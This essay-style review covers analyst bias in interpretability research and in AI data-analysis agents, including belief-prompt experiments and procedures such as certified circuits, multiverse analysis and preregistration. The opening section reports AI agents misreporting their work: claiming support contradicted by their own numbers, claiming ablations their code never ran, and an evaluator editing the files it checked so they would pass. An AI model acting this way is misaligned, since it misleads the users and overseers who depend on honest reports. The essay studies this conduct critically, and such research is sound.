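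One failure comes close to directional bias, because the agent's conclusion followed the expected result instead of the data. The agent was replicating the indirect-object study and reported that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis. The original circuit had kept 87% of the model's logit difference, but the agent's circuit kept −4.2%, so on average it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorised the published finding. But their instructions had also given it the hypothesis to test, so the error could equally reflect a tendency to confirm whatever the user proposes.

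Other failures were similar. In a project on unanswerable questions, an agent claimed that its circuit was important, although removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the project, Tan describes agents that claimed to have run ablations their code didn't contain. One "validation" only checked whether a component was on the list the agent had started with.

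Some discrepancies made results look weaker. An agent studying acronyms calculated a correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that it had used only the first 20 examples, and the full dataset gave 0.72. People's projects had problems too. One repository lacked the code for two experiments reported in its paper.

The evaluator has a bias of its own. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, and Bai and colleagues noticed that it tended to avoid giving negative feedback. They restricted its access to files, ran every evaluation three times and passed an item only if it passed all three. That rule makes the evaluator stricter, but it also gives it three chances to find a fault, while the human reviewer has one. Some of the extra faults it reported may also be minor, because it often marked repeated code as redundant where the humans did not.

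The human comparison is also limited, because each project had a single reviewer, drawn from three of the paper's authors. The fresh session that repeats an experiment uses the same model as the original agent. A separate check looks for signs that the agent relied on memorised information, but Claude did not mention a circuit it could recite, which suggests that such signs may be hard to find.

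## AI analysts given different prior beliefs

When an agent reports strong support for a hypothesis that its own numbers contradict, it is hard to tell whether it remembered the published answer, deferred to its instructions or made a mistake. To isolate the effect of an expectation, researchers need to give analysts different expectations and identical data. Three research teams did this in 2026 with AI agents that carry out statistical analyses. The agents studied subjects such as immigration, coffee and soccer, so the results apply to interpretability only by analogy, but the experiments measure directional bias directly.

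### Human teams with the same data

These experiments build on studies in which many human teams analysed one dataset. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams records on 2,053 soccer players and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. The teams used 21 combinations of control variables, and some of the choices were hard to settle. For example, ten teams controlled for a player's club or league, but the data gave these only for the season of collection, while the red cards covered each player's career.

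Before seeing the data, the team leaders had rated how likely they thought the effect was. Those beliefs did not readily explain the spread of results, and neither did the analysts' expertise or the ratings they gave each other's methods.

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significantly different from zero. The teams drew 89 conclusions, because some judged two measures of immigration separately. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and called it untestable with the data in 12. Breznau and colleagues catalogued the teams' modelling decisions in detail, but 95.2% of the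 variation in estimates remained unexplained. The researchers' attitudes to immigration had no significant association with their results.

Engzell (2023) objects in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that the teams were testing several hypotheses instead of one, because the data contained six measures of policy support and at least two measures of immigration. Miller and colleagues made much the same point about circuits when they argued that the ablation partly determines the task.

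Brain imaging is closer to interpretability in that its analysts pass their data through long software pipelines. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020), 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses, fixed in advance, on the same scans. According to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, no two teams prepared the images with the same pipeline, and the differences affected their conclusions. Using standard software evidently did not make the teams' analyses uniform.

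These studies show that human analysts' results are unstable, but the evidence that beliefs steer them is disputed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the immigration study and found that teams that favoured immigration reported more positive effects of immigration on support for social programmes, while teams that opposed it reported more negative ones. An earlier version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, adds that teams with strong views on either side used methods that their peers rated lower. But Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, traced the result to a coding error that had effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams, all of which went against the ideology hypothesis. Once they corrected the error, the effect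 was no longer statistically significant. Whether beliefs appear to steer analysts seems to depend on how the data are analysed, since Breznau is an author of both the study that found no link and the one that found it.

All of these comparisons also rely on beliefs that people already held. Researchers who favour immigration may differ from those who oppose it in training or discipline, and those differences could affect their methods too. With AI agents, an experimenter can assign the belief and keep everything else the same.

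### Holding a belief and following an order

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with agents built on four language models. They used the soccer data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a long-running survey of American voters. Each agent received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then chose its own data cleaning, control variables and statistical model. The agents otherwise differed only in their persona, the part of the prompt that describes the analyst's attitude. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and passed 3,303 (67%).

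| Persona | What the prompt adds or changes | Runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 23% |
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Positive | The hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Confirmation seeking | Search exhaustively for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strong confirmation seeking | The same, with an order to succeed no matter how | 57% |

Agents with the last persona declared the hypothesis supported more often than agents with the negative one, by 34 percentage points on the voter survey and 66 on the programming trial.

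Those figures are weak evidence of how belief affects an analysis, however, because the last two prompts explicitly request bias, and an agent that complies is following instructions. The fair test of belief is to compare the negative and positive personas, and Bertran and colleagues found only a modest difference in support between them. On two of the three datasets, the *p*-values from both personas were hardly distinguishable from those of the standard persona.

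The auditor narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. It may also have been biased, because it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four analyst models. Under the standard persona, it rejected 5% of Sonnet's runs and between 19% and 29% of the runs by the other three. The study's design can't show whether Sonnet did better work or the auditor was lenient towards Sonnet's style.

In pilot runs, some agents skipped the soccer data and recited the published findings. Haklay and colleagues found the same weakness when Claude listed the heads of the indirect-object circuit from memory.

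### Ten rounds and one final choice

Miao and colleagues found a much larger effect of belief. They chose four questions on which researchers disagree: the effect of immigration on support for the welfare state, of coffee on health, of social media on teenagers' mental health, and of the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body weight. For each question, they wrote two short paragraphs with opposing beliefs and gave each one to 20 agents. Every agent also received the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none was asked for a particular result. An agent then worked as follows:

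1. Fit ten statistical models and record the results.
2. Look at everything so far and design ten more.
3. Continue for ten rounds, which gives 100 models.
4. Choose one of the 100 as the finding to report.

This produced 160 reports. An AI reviewer running on a different company's model found no major methodological errors in 137 of them (86%), and the results below cover only those.

On immigration, agents with opposing beliefs reported effects that differed by an average of 0.020. The gap between human teams with opposing views was 0.028, so the agents' gap was 72% as large. Auspurg and Brüderl dispute the human data, and a correction could change that percentage but not the gap between the agents.

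The most convincing result comes from a test in which Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, leaving only chance links with attitudes to welfare. The agents still differed by 0.008 in the direction of their beliefs, about 40% of the gap on the real data. As in a dead-salmon test, there was no real effect to find, so no fact about immigration could have produced the disagreement.

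The gap also persisted when a different agent, OpenAI's Codex, did the work. It persisted when every agent had to estimate the same quantity, so Engzell's objection can't explain the whole gap.

Because the agents recorded every model, Miao and colleagues could see when the agents' beliefs affected the results. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap widened from round to round as the agents explored different kinds of model, and widened again at the end when they chose which model to report. Both exploration and selection contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

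The choice of how to measure immigration shows how exploration works. An analyst can measure it as a stock, the share of immigrants in the population, or as a flow, the change in that share. After adjustment for other choices, using flows raised the odds of a positive estimate about fivefold, and using stocks cut them to about a ninth. Agents that favoured immigration used flows more often and stocks less often than agents that opposed it. Both measures are defensible, so a reader who saw only the final model would have no reason to object to the choice.

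The agents' notes show the same thing on a smaller scale. Two agents with opposite beliefs found almost the same small negative association. The one that opposed immigration recorded it as a consistent pattern. The other suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result, and planned to adjust for them. This precaution is sensible, and becomes a bias only if the agent would have skipped it after a positive result. Gelman and Loken use the term "forking paths" for analysis choices that depend on the data in this way. Adjusting for countries didn't reliably produce the result the agent favored, because it made positive estimates somewhat less likely overall.

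People could not easily spot the problem either. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field judged 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. At least two of the three passed the analysis in 31 cases. The reviewers agreed only weakly, so a pass is not strong evidence of quality. They also saw only a summary of the chosen model, and could not have learned about the other 99 from it.

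### A stated belief that moved very little

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the immigration question to two agents with newer models, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent did 20 runs under each of three prompts. One prompt was neutral. Another described the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who wants tougher immigration laws. The third instructed the agent to try several defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis.

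The stated belief left the estimates almost unchanged. The average effect moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents, which is slightly away from the belief. The table gives the number of runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis:

| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Instruction to select support | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

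Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the belief changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates or verdicts. The evidence that methods changed is tentative. Claude Code tended to include more countries and Codex tended to use more elaborate models, but none of the changes in individual choices was statistically detectable. The conclusion that estimates and verdicts did not change is also uncertain. A rise from 2 to 5 runs in 20 could easily be chance, but a test this small could also easily miss a real effect of 15 percentage points.

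The instruction to select support reversed nearly all of Claude Code's verdicts but changed its estimates little. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, so someone who checked only the estimates would have missed the reversal.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans defined what would count as support, for example four negative and significant results out of six. Under the instruction to select support, only 8 of 20 did. But missing rules seem to be only part of the explanation. None of the 11 neutral runs with a rule supported the hypothesis. Under the instruction to select support, 18 runs supported it and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least 6 runs with a rule must have supported it. Some of those rules may have been easier to satisfy, and some runs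 may not have followed them.

### Why the results differ

The three experiments used similar prompts for belief and got different answers.

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Opposing beliefs | One belief against none | Hypothesis false against hypothesis true |
| Order of work | Ten rounds, each informed by the last | A written plan, then the analysis | Left to the agent |
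| Estimate compared | The one model the agent chose | The average of all its models | The one estimate in its report |
| Effect of belief | Clear gap on all four questions | None detected | Modest |

Averaging can hide selection completely. Suppose two agents each fit four models and get −3, −1, 1 and 3. Both sets of results average 0. If one agent reports −3 and the other reports 3, their findings differ by 6. Alizadeh and colleagues' main comparison would show no gap here, while Miao and colleagues' would show a large one.

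But averaging can't be the whole explanation. Miao and colleagues also found a gap in the tenth-round average, before any agent had selected a model, and the verdicts that Alizadeh and colleagues collected should reflect selection too.

Feedback is probably the more important difference. Miao and colleagues required the agents to review their results and try again nine times, and the gap was close to zero before the first review. Alizadeh and colleagues had each agent write a plan before it started. The plans were a loose constraint, since Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many models as planned, but many of the extra models were probably variations on the plan rather than a new search.

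The size of the gap also depends on which prompts are compared. If a pro-immigration belief and an anti-immigration belief move the result by the same amount in opposite directions, the gap between them is twice the gap between either one and a neutral prompt. The newer models may also be harder to influence. Neither team varied the number of rounds or compared runs with and without a plan, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

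On present evidence, a belief in the prompt can bias an agent's findings even when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular answer, but it doesn't always. Bias seems most likely when the agent can see its results, try again and choose which result to report.

### 150 agents with no assigned belief

Agents can also favour certain answers without being given a prior belief. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large American stock fund from 2015 to 2024. All the agents received the same prompts, but 100 ran on Sonnet and 50 on Opus.

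On some questions, most of the disagreement came from a single choice. When agents were asked whether trading volume had grown, the choice between measuring it in dollars and counting shares explained 95% of the variation in their estimates. Agents that used dollars found that volume rose 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. Both can be right, because if the price of a share rises, investors can trade fewer shares for more money.

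The agents' choices depended strongly on which language model they ran on. Among the Sonnet agents, 87% measured market efficiency with autocorrelation, while every Opus agent used another standard statistic, the variance ratio. Someone who picks Opus for its price or speed therefore also picks a statistical method, probably without knowing it. In the terms used for circuit discovery, this is an inherited default, but it comes from the model's training rather than a settings file.

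Such a default can also make agents agree for a poor reason. All 150 agents estimated a trend by ordinary regression, whereas 58% of the human teams in an earlier study used relative changes instead. The instructions may have encouraged the agents' choice, since they asked for an average change per year.

Gao and Xiao then tried to bring the agents' estimates closer together. Written reviews from other AI agents led 42% of them to change their measure, but the spread of estimates hardly changed. They then showed the agents the five top-rated reports. Among agents whose measures converged, the spread fell by 80% to 99%, mostly through imitation. On trading volume, imitation led 87% of the agents that had used dollars to switch to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares to switch to dollars. Agreement among agents that have read each other's work is therefore weak evidence that they have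 found the right answer.

### From survey data to circuits

Miao and colleagues' agents had many defensible analyses to choose from, feedback between rounds, a single result to report and an expectation to satisfy. Whether the findings carry over to interpretability depends on how closely circuit research matches these conditions.

Circuit research offers many defensible analyses, as the thousands of dissimilar circuits in Mahale's grid show. An analyst can find an expected answer even if it is uncommon. Only 29% of the immigration models gave a positive estimate, yet agents that favoured immigration still reported more positive effects. An edge that appears in 30% of the circuits from defensible settings would be about as easy to find. Some choices also have predictable effects, as the stock and flow measures did. With ACDC, for example, choosing logit difference as the metric removes the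 heads that push against the right answer.

Feedback between rounds depends on how people use the method. In a single run of ACDC or EAP-IG with settings fixed in advance, expectations cannot influence the search. Such a run resembles the first round of the immigration experiment, where the gap was close to zero. This supports the view that automation removes bias, at least from that stage. But feedback returns when researchers repeat the whole cycle until they are satisfied, as Conmy and colleagues describe, and it is built into Haklay and colleagues' agent.

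Researchers also usually publish one main circuit for a task, although some, like Conmy and colleagues, include sweeps over many settings. Miao and colleagues' agents fitted 100 models in about 15 minutes for $1.68, and gradient methods such as EAP make it similarly easy to try many circuits and discard all but one.

The analyst's expectation is the least certain part of the comparison. Both people and language models can give the accepted answer for a famous task such as indirect object identification. An agent asked to replicate the result, like the agent Bai and colleagues checked, also receives that answer as the hypothesis to test. On a task nobody has explained, an analyst may not expect any particular head or layer to matter. The analyst may still aim for a small circuit with a high faithfulness score, which could bias the choice of settings without favouring any specific mechanism.

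Anyone with access to a network can also test a claim about a circuit by running the network on new prompts and switching off the parts in question. Survey researchers cannot rerun the past 30 years of immigration, so a false claim that a head is essential should be easier to catch than a doubtful claim about immigration. This advantage is smaller when several different circuits pass the same tests, because new prompts may not favour one over another.

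The analogy therefore gives good reason to expect directional bias when a person or an agent repeatedly adjusts a circuit search, and less reason to expect it from one search with fixed settings. It is no basis for estimating how large the bias would be. Mahale varied the settings, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results, and Bai and colleagues checked finished projects, but none of them gave analysts opposing beliefs about the same network.

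A direct test could follow Miao and colleagues' design closely. Mahale's indirect-object circuits lay sometimes in early layers and sometimes in late ones, so either belief would sound plausible for a similar task. The experiment could run like this:

1. Choose a task with no published circuit, so that agents can't recall the answer.
2. Tell half the agents that early layers do the work and the other half that late layers do.
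3. Give them all the same network, prompts, tools and number of rounds, and record every circuit they find.
4. Have each agent choose one circuit to report.
5. Compare the average layer of the edges in the first round, the last round and the reported circuits.
6. Repeat the experiment on a network with shuffled weights.

A gap that appeared only in later rounds would suggest that feedback caused it, and fixing the settings in advance should remove most of it. A gap in the first round would mean that the belief had already affected the initial settings. The shuffled network would serve the same purpose as the shuffled immigration data. If agents reported early or late circuits in it depending on what they had been told, the difference could not come from a mechanism the network had learned.

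## Procedures that expose or fix the remaining choices

Researchers have proposed several ways to limit the choices that automated interpretability leaves open. Some fix a choice before the analysis starts, and others show how the result depends on it.

### Certificates against changes in the prompts

The most formal of these guarantees covers the examples that a researcher uses to find a circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, adapt randomized smoothing, a technique that runs a system on many randomly altered inputs and derives a guarantee from how consistent its outputs are. Their procedure works with any search algorithm:

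1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability *p*, and run the search on the rest.
2. Do this 1,000 times and count how often each component enters the circuit.
3. Include a component if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and exclude it if it is absent from more than τ. Abstain on the others, which also keeps them out of the circuit.

Suppose someone then adds, removes or replaces *r* examples. A random subset contains none of the changed examples with probability *p*ʳ, and on such a subset the search returns the same circuit as before. A component's share of the runs can therefore change by at most 1 − *p*ʳ. If the share started above τ, it stays above one half as long as

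*r* ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*

With *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the guarantee covers one changed example, because one change can lower the share by at most 0.40. Anani and colleagues say the certified circuit doesn't change under such edits, but their proof guarantees only that the majority vote stays the same. A component whose share fell from 0.96 to 0.56 would keep its majority, but the procedure would abstain on it if rerun on the edited dataset.

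The procedure seems to remove some accidental components. In an image classifier's circuit for "digital watch", the neurons the procedure kept responded to watch faces and dials, while many of those it dropped responded to hands and wrists. Across 100 classes, certified circuits classified 95% of the images correctly with 34% of the network's components, while ordinary circuits classified 83% correctly with 70% of the components.

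The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the full model scored only 78%. On a set of deliberately difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full model 7%. A circuit that does so much better than the model is a poor description of how the model works. Anani and colleagues also tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would get a perfect score for crocodiles.

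In GPT-2 small, they applied the procedure to EAP-IG. On the indirect-object task, certified circuits reached 100% accuracy with 13% of the edges, compared with 30% for ordinary circuits. On Greater-Than, certified circuits reached 100% accuracy with 1% of the edges, compared with 4% for ordinary circuits. They tried nine combinations of *p* and τ for each task and reported the best.

For Greater-Than, the guarantee covers 50 changes to a dataset of 100 prompts, which required deleting each prompt with probability *p* = 0.99. The average subset then has one prompt, and about 37% should be empty (0.99¹⁰⁰). An edge needed more than 90% of the votes, so either the empty subsets voted for edges or the software replaced them. If they voted, much of the guarantee comes from runs without any prompts.

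Even with a sound certificate of this kind, the researcher still chooses the metric, the replacement values and the circuit size. The certificate also wouldn't cover a new way of corrupting all 100 prompts, because that would change every example.

### A bar for stability

Méloux and colleagues propose a simpler rule. Researchers should rerun the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples and report the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits, along with the variation in the circuits' error. They tentatively suggest an average above 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. At 0.8, two circuits of equal size share 89% of their edges. Their own bootstrap circuits averaged 0.561 across all tasks and models.

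The average index is very informative, but it makes a poor target. A researcher could raise it by using prompts from a single template or by enlarging the circuit, since circuits that include the whole network are always identical. Méloux and colleagues also recommend varying the settings and the corrupted inputs, and disclosing when a mechanism appears only under particular settings. They suggest no threshold for passing these additional checks, which cover more of the researcher's choices.

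One team in the competition that Arad and colleagues describe selected for stability by resampling the prompts and discarding edges whose scores changed sign between samples. It also made two other changes to how it selected edges. Its circuits followed the full model at least as closely as EAP-IG's in six of nine comparisons. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, however, their distance from the model was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. Because the team tested all three changes together, we can't tell how much the stability filter contributed to either result.

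### Statistical tests for a finished circuit

Stability alone can't show that a circuit is right, since a search can repeat the same mistake. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

| Property | Comparison | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit preserves the behaviour | Circuit and full model on each prompt | Each outscores the other about half the time |
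| Nothing outside the circuit carries the behaviour | Full model and the model without the circuit | Their scores are statistically independent |
| The circuit has no redundant edges | Each edge and edges from random paths added to the circuit | Removing the edge does more damage than removing 90% of the random ones |

Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits. The two from toy transformers compiled from known programs behaved as an ideal circuit should. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. Of these, a circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the second and third tests, the docstring circuit passed only the third, and the indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about a fifth of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and half from the Greater-Than circuit with little loss of faithfulness. The human researchers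 had still found something real, since both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges.

A circuit passes these tests unless the data provide strong evidence against it, so it is more likely to pass when the researcher uses fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often a flawed circuit passes the first two tests. The researcher also chooses the tolerance, the significance level and how to draw random circuits.

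The replacement value still matters. When Shi and colleagues took replacement values from corrupted prompts, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out only the indirect-object or Greater-Than circuit. This odd result disappeared when they used zeros instead.

### Reporting all 72 circuits

In a multiverse analysis, the researcher runs every defensible combination of settings and reports the whole distribution of results. A specification curve sorts these results by size and shows which decisions produced each one (*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, 2026).

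Suppose, as an invented example, that a researcher wants to know whether a behaviour depends mainly on a model's early or late layers. Three ablations, two metrics, four thresholds and three sets of prompts are all defensible, which gives 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 circuits. The researcher counts how many have most of their edges in the late layers:

| Ablation | Circuits | Mostly late | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
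| Zero | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| Mean | 24 | 18 | 75% |
| Resample | 24 | 21 | 88% |
| All | 72 | 45 | 63% |

A paper with only one of these circuits could truthfully report either answer. The full table shows that late layers are the more common answer and that zero ablation accounts for most of the exceptions. The chance that two different circuits from the set disagree is

1 − (45 × 44 + 27 × 26) / (72 × 71) = 48%

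Mahale applies the same idea to a much larger grid and proposes a rule for companies that submit circuits to regulators as evidence of how an AI system works. The company would publish a list of defensible settings, with a citation for each, and use fixed code to turn every circuit into a written claim. It would then report the share of settings that lead to the most common claim. The loosest standard Mahale considers requires a share of 80%. Mahale's own grid would fail with 41%, as would the invented example with 63%.

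Such shares depend on how many settings of each kind survive. One metric made up a quarter of Mahale's planned grid but 52% of the circuits that passed the acceptance rule. Pooling circuits of different sizes can also reverse a comparison. Across all sizes, claims from Mahale's circuits disagreed in 73% of pairs, against 68% for random circuits. Among circuits of equal size, the figures were 27% for Mahale's circuits and 42% for random ones. A multiverse therefore needs a breakdown by setting and circuit size as well as a total.

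### The m-value

Miao and colleagues use a multiverse to measure how unusual a reported result is. Their m-value resembles a *p*-value, but it keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. If *t* is the reported result and *T* is the result of a sound analysis drawn at random, then

*m* = 2 × min{P(*T* ≤ *t*), P(*T* ≥ *t*)}

For a circuit, *T* could be the average layer of its edges. If 12 of 1,000 circuits had an average at least as late as the published circuit's, *m* would be 2 × 0.012 = 0.024.

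Miao and colleagues estimate the distribution of *T* with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, they added 20 AI agents with no assigned belief to the 40 with opposing beliefs, and pooled every model the agents fitted. An AI reviewer removed analyses with major errors, which left 4,392 of more than 6,000. The whole set cost about $100.

Miao and colleagues then placed 897 estimates from 42 human teams in this distribution. Of these, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% and 1.8% in the most extreme 1%. Of the human teams' statistically significant results, 40% fell in the most extreme 5%, compared with 17% of the agents' significant results. They consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

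A small *m*-value could also mean that the agents explored too little. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never produced, and some of these may look extreme for that reason. A small value is a good reason to ask how someone arrived at an analysis, but it doesn't prove that they searched for the result. The value also depends on the agents' prompts and assigned beliefs. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the distribution with a different agent, the new and original distributions agreed 93% of the time on whether a human result had *m* below 0.05.

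### Preregistration

A researcher who preregisters a study publishes the analysis plan before seeing the results. In Gelman and Loken's terms, this fixes the analysis choices, φ, so they can't depend on how the data turn out. Mahale did this for the circuit grid, recording the settings, decision rules and thresholds in a public repository before the main run. Mahale also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each outcome, and kept a dated list of later changes to the plan.

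Preregistration can also lock in a poor measure. Mahale had planned to test whether the written claims varied more than the circuits' behaviour. They did, by 0.33, which exceeded the required margin of 0.10. But when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the difference fell short of the margin at six of the ten sizes, and at five of those six it was negative. The paper reports the first result because it was planned, and adds the comparison by size because the planned result alone would mislead.

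A plan like this suits a study with a definite question. Much circuit research is exploratory, and a researcher may not know which heads will matter. The researcher could still fix the prompts, search settings and evaluation in advance without committing to an explanation.

### The same choices for everyone

A shared benchmark fixes choices for many research teams. For MIB, Mueller and colleagues supply the tasks, the models, the metrics and a corrupted version of every prompt. Teams upload their circuits for scoring on private test data, so they can't pick an ablation or test set that favors their circuits.

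A shared benchmark removes individual discretion by giving everyone the same default. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that no metric is perfect and that the corrupted input largely defines the task. They evaluate circuits using replacement values from corrupted prompts, and as they expected, searches that used the same kind of replacement scored best. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, EAP's distance from the full model was 0.03 with corrupted prompts and 0.29 with averages. But in an artificial model with a known circuit, EAP identified the correct edges slightly better with averages (0.78 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect). One artificial model is limited evidence, but the two tests clearly favor different replacement values.

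The way MIB combines circuit sizes is another default. Write *M* for the metric and *k* for the share of the network's edges in the circuit. The benchmark calculates

*f*(*k*) = [*M*(circuit) − *M*(everything ablated)] / [*M*(full model) − *M*(everything ablated)]

distance = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*, for *k* from 0 to 1

The score doesn't depend on a single threshold, but circuits with more than a fifth of the edges make up 80% of the range of sizes it covers. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing up to 2% of the edges and everything from 5% upwards. Drawing straight lines between the measured sizes gives a distance of 0.02 + ½ × 0.03 = 0.035, almost as good as EAP's 0.03. A researcher who wants a circuit small enough to read could choose this method from the leaderboard and find it useless.

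Teams that all work on the same tasks may also learn to do well on those tasks and little else. Mueller and colleagues warn of this and chose two of their four tasks because interpretability researchers had rarely studied them.

### Who decides what is defensible

One objection to all these procedures is that they only move the researcher's discretion up a level. Somebody still has to choose which dataset to certify, what standard a circuit must meet and which settings to include in the multiverse. If those choices favour a particular answer, the procedure will make that answer look more objective than it is.

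This could happen with the 72 circuits. A critic might argue that zero ablation doesn't belong on the list, citing Geng and colleagues' finding that faithfulness scores under zero ablation often rank circuits in the wrong order. Without it, 39 of the remaining 48 circuits (81%) support the late layers, so the claim now passes Mahale's loosest standard, which it had failed. The critic's argument is respectable, but someone who had already seen the table and wanted the claim to pass would find it easier to accept.

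Adding poor settings to the list can make a sound result look fragile. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) re-examines three well-known multiverses from social science and keeps only the analyses that fit explicit assumptions about what causes what. One result still looked fragile. In another case, a notorious instability came from analyses that the assumptions didn't support. The third result had been judged fragile but no longer looked fragile.

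In Gao and Xiao's procedure, one AI agent lists the possible choices in a published study, and a second rates whether each is valid before anyone has seen an estimate. Other agents run the approved combinations and check the work. Gao and Xiao applied this procedure to ten papers from a management journal, which produced 1,755 estimates. A paper's main conclusion kept its direction and statistical significance in 0% to 78% of the valid analyses, depending on the paper. In three papers, the second agent rated the original researchers' main choice invalid.

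Because the rating comes before the results, no agent can reject a setting for giving an unwelcome result. But the second agent's judgement has replaced the researcher's, and Gao and Xiao's pilot showed that language models have strong methodological preferences. A field that relied on one model to approve its lists would inherit that model's preferences.

The best reply to the objection is that publishing the list lets critics challenge choices that would otherwise go unreported. A critic who objects to zero ablation can remove it and recalculate the share without new experiments. The same 72 circuits are enough to test all 2,205 lists that keep at least one option of each kind (7 × 3 × 15 × 7, including the full list). If the late layers win under nearly all of them, the choice of list hardly matters. If the result depends on zero ablation, the remaining disagreement is about whether to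 include it.

This reply is convincing about selective reporting, because a researcher can no longer present one favourable setting as if it were the only one. It is less convincing about omissions such as optimal ablation, which learns the replacement values that do the least damage. Mahale's grid leaves that method out because it includes only what one software library offers, and recalculating the results from the existing circuits can't show what the method would have found. A list of settings also can't show which one gives the right answer, and many settings may agree because they share a flaw.

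Automation makes full reporting much more practical. With saved intermediate results, Anani and colleagues ran 1,000 searches on an image model and certified the circuit in 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a single search. Gao and Xiao's method costs tens of dollars per paper. But automation makes selective reporting just as easy, since a researcher can run all 72 settings and publish only the circuit that fits. A complete log of the runs would expose this, as it did for Miao and colleagues' agents, but neither a log nor a dated preregistration would reveal settings the researcher had already tried privately.
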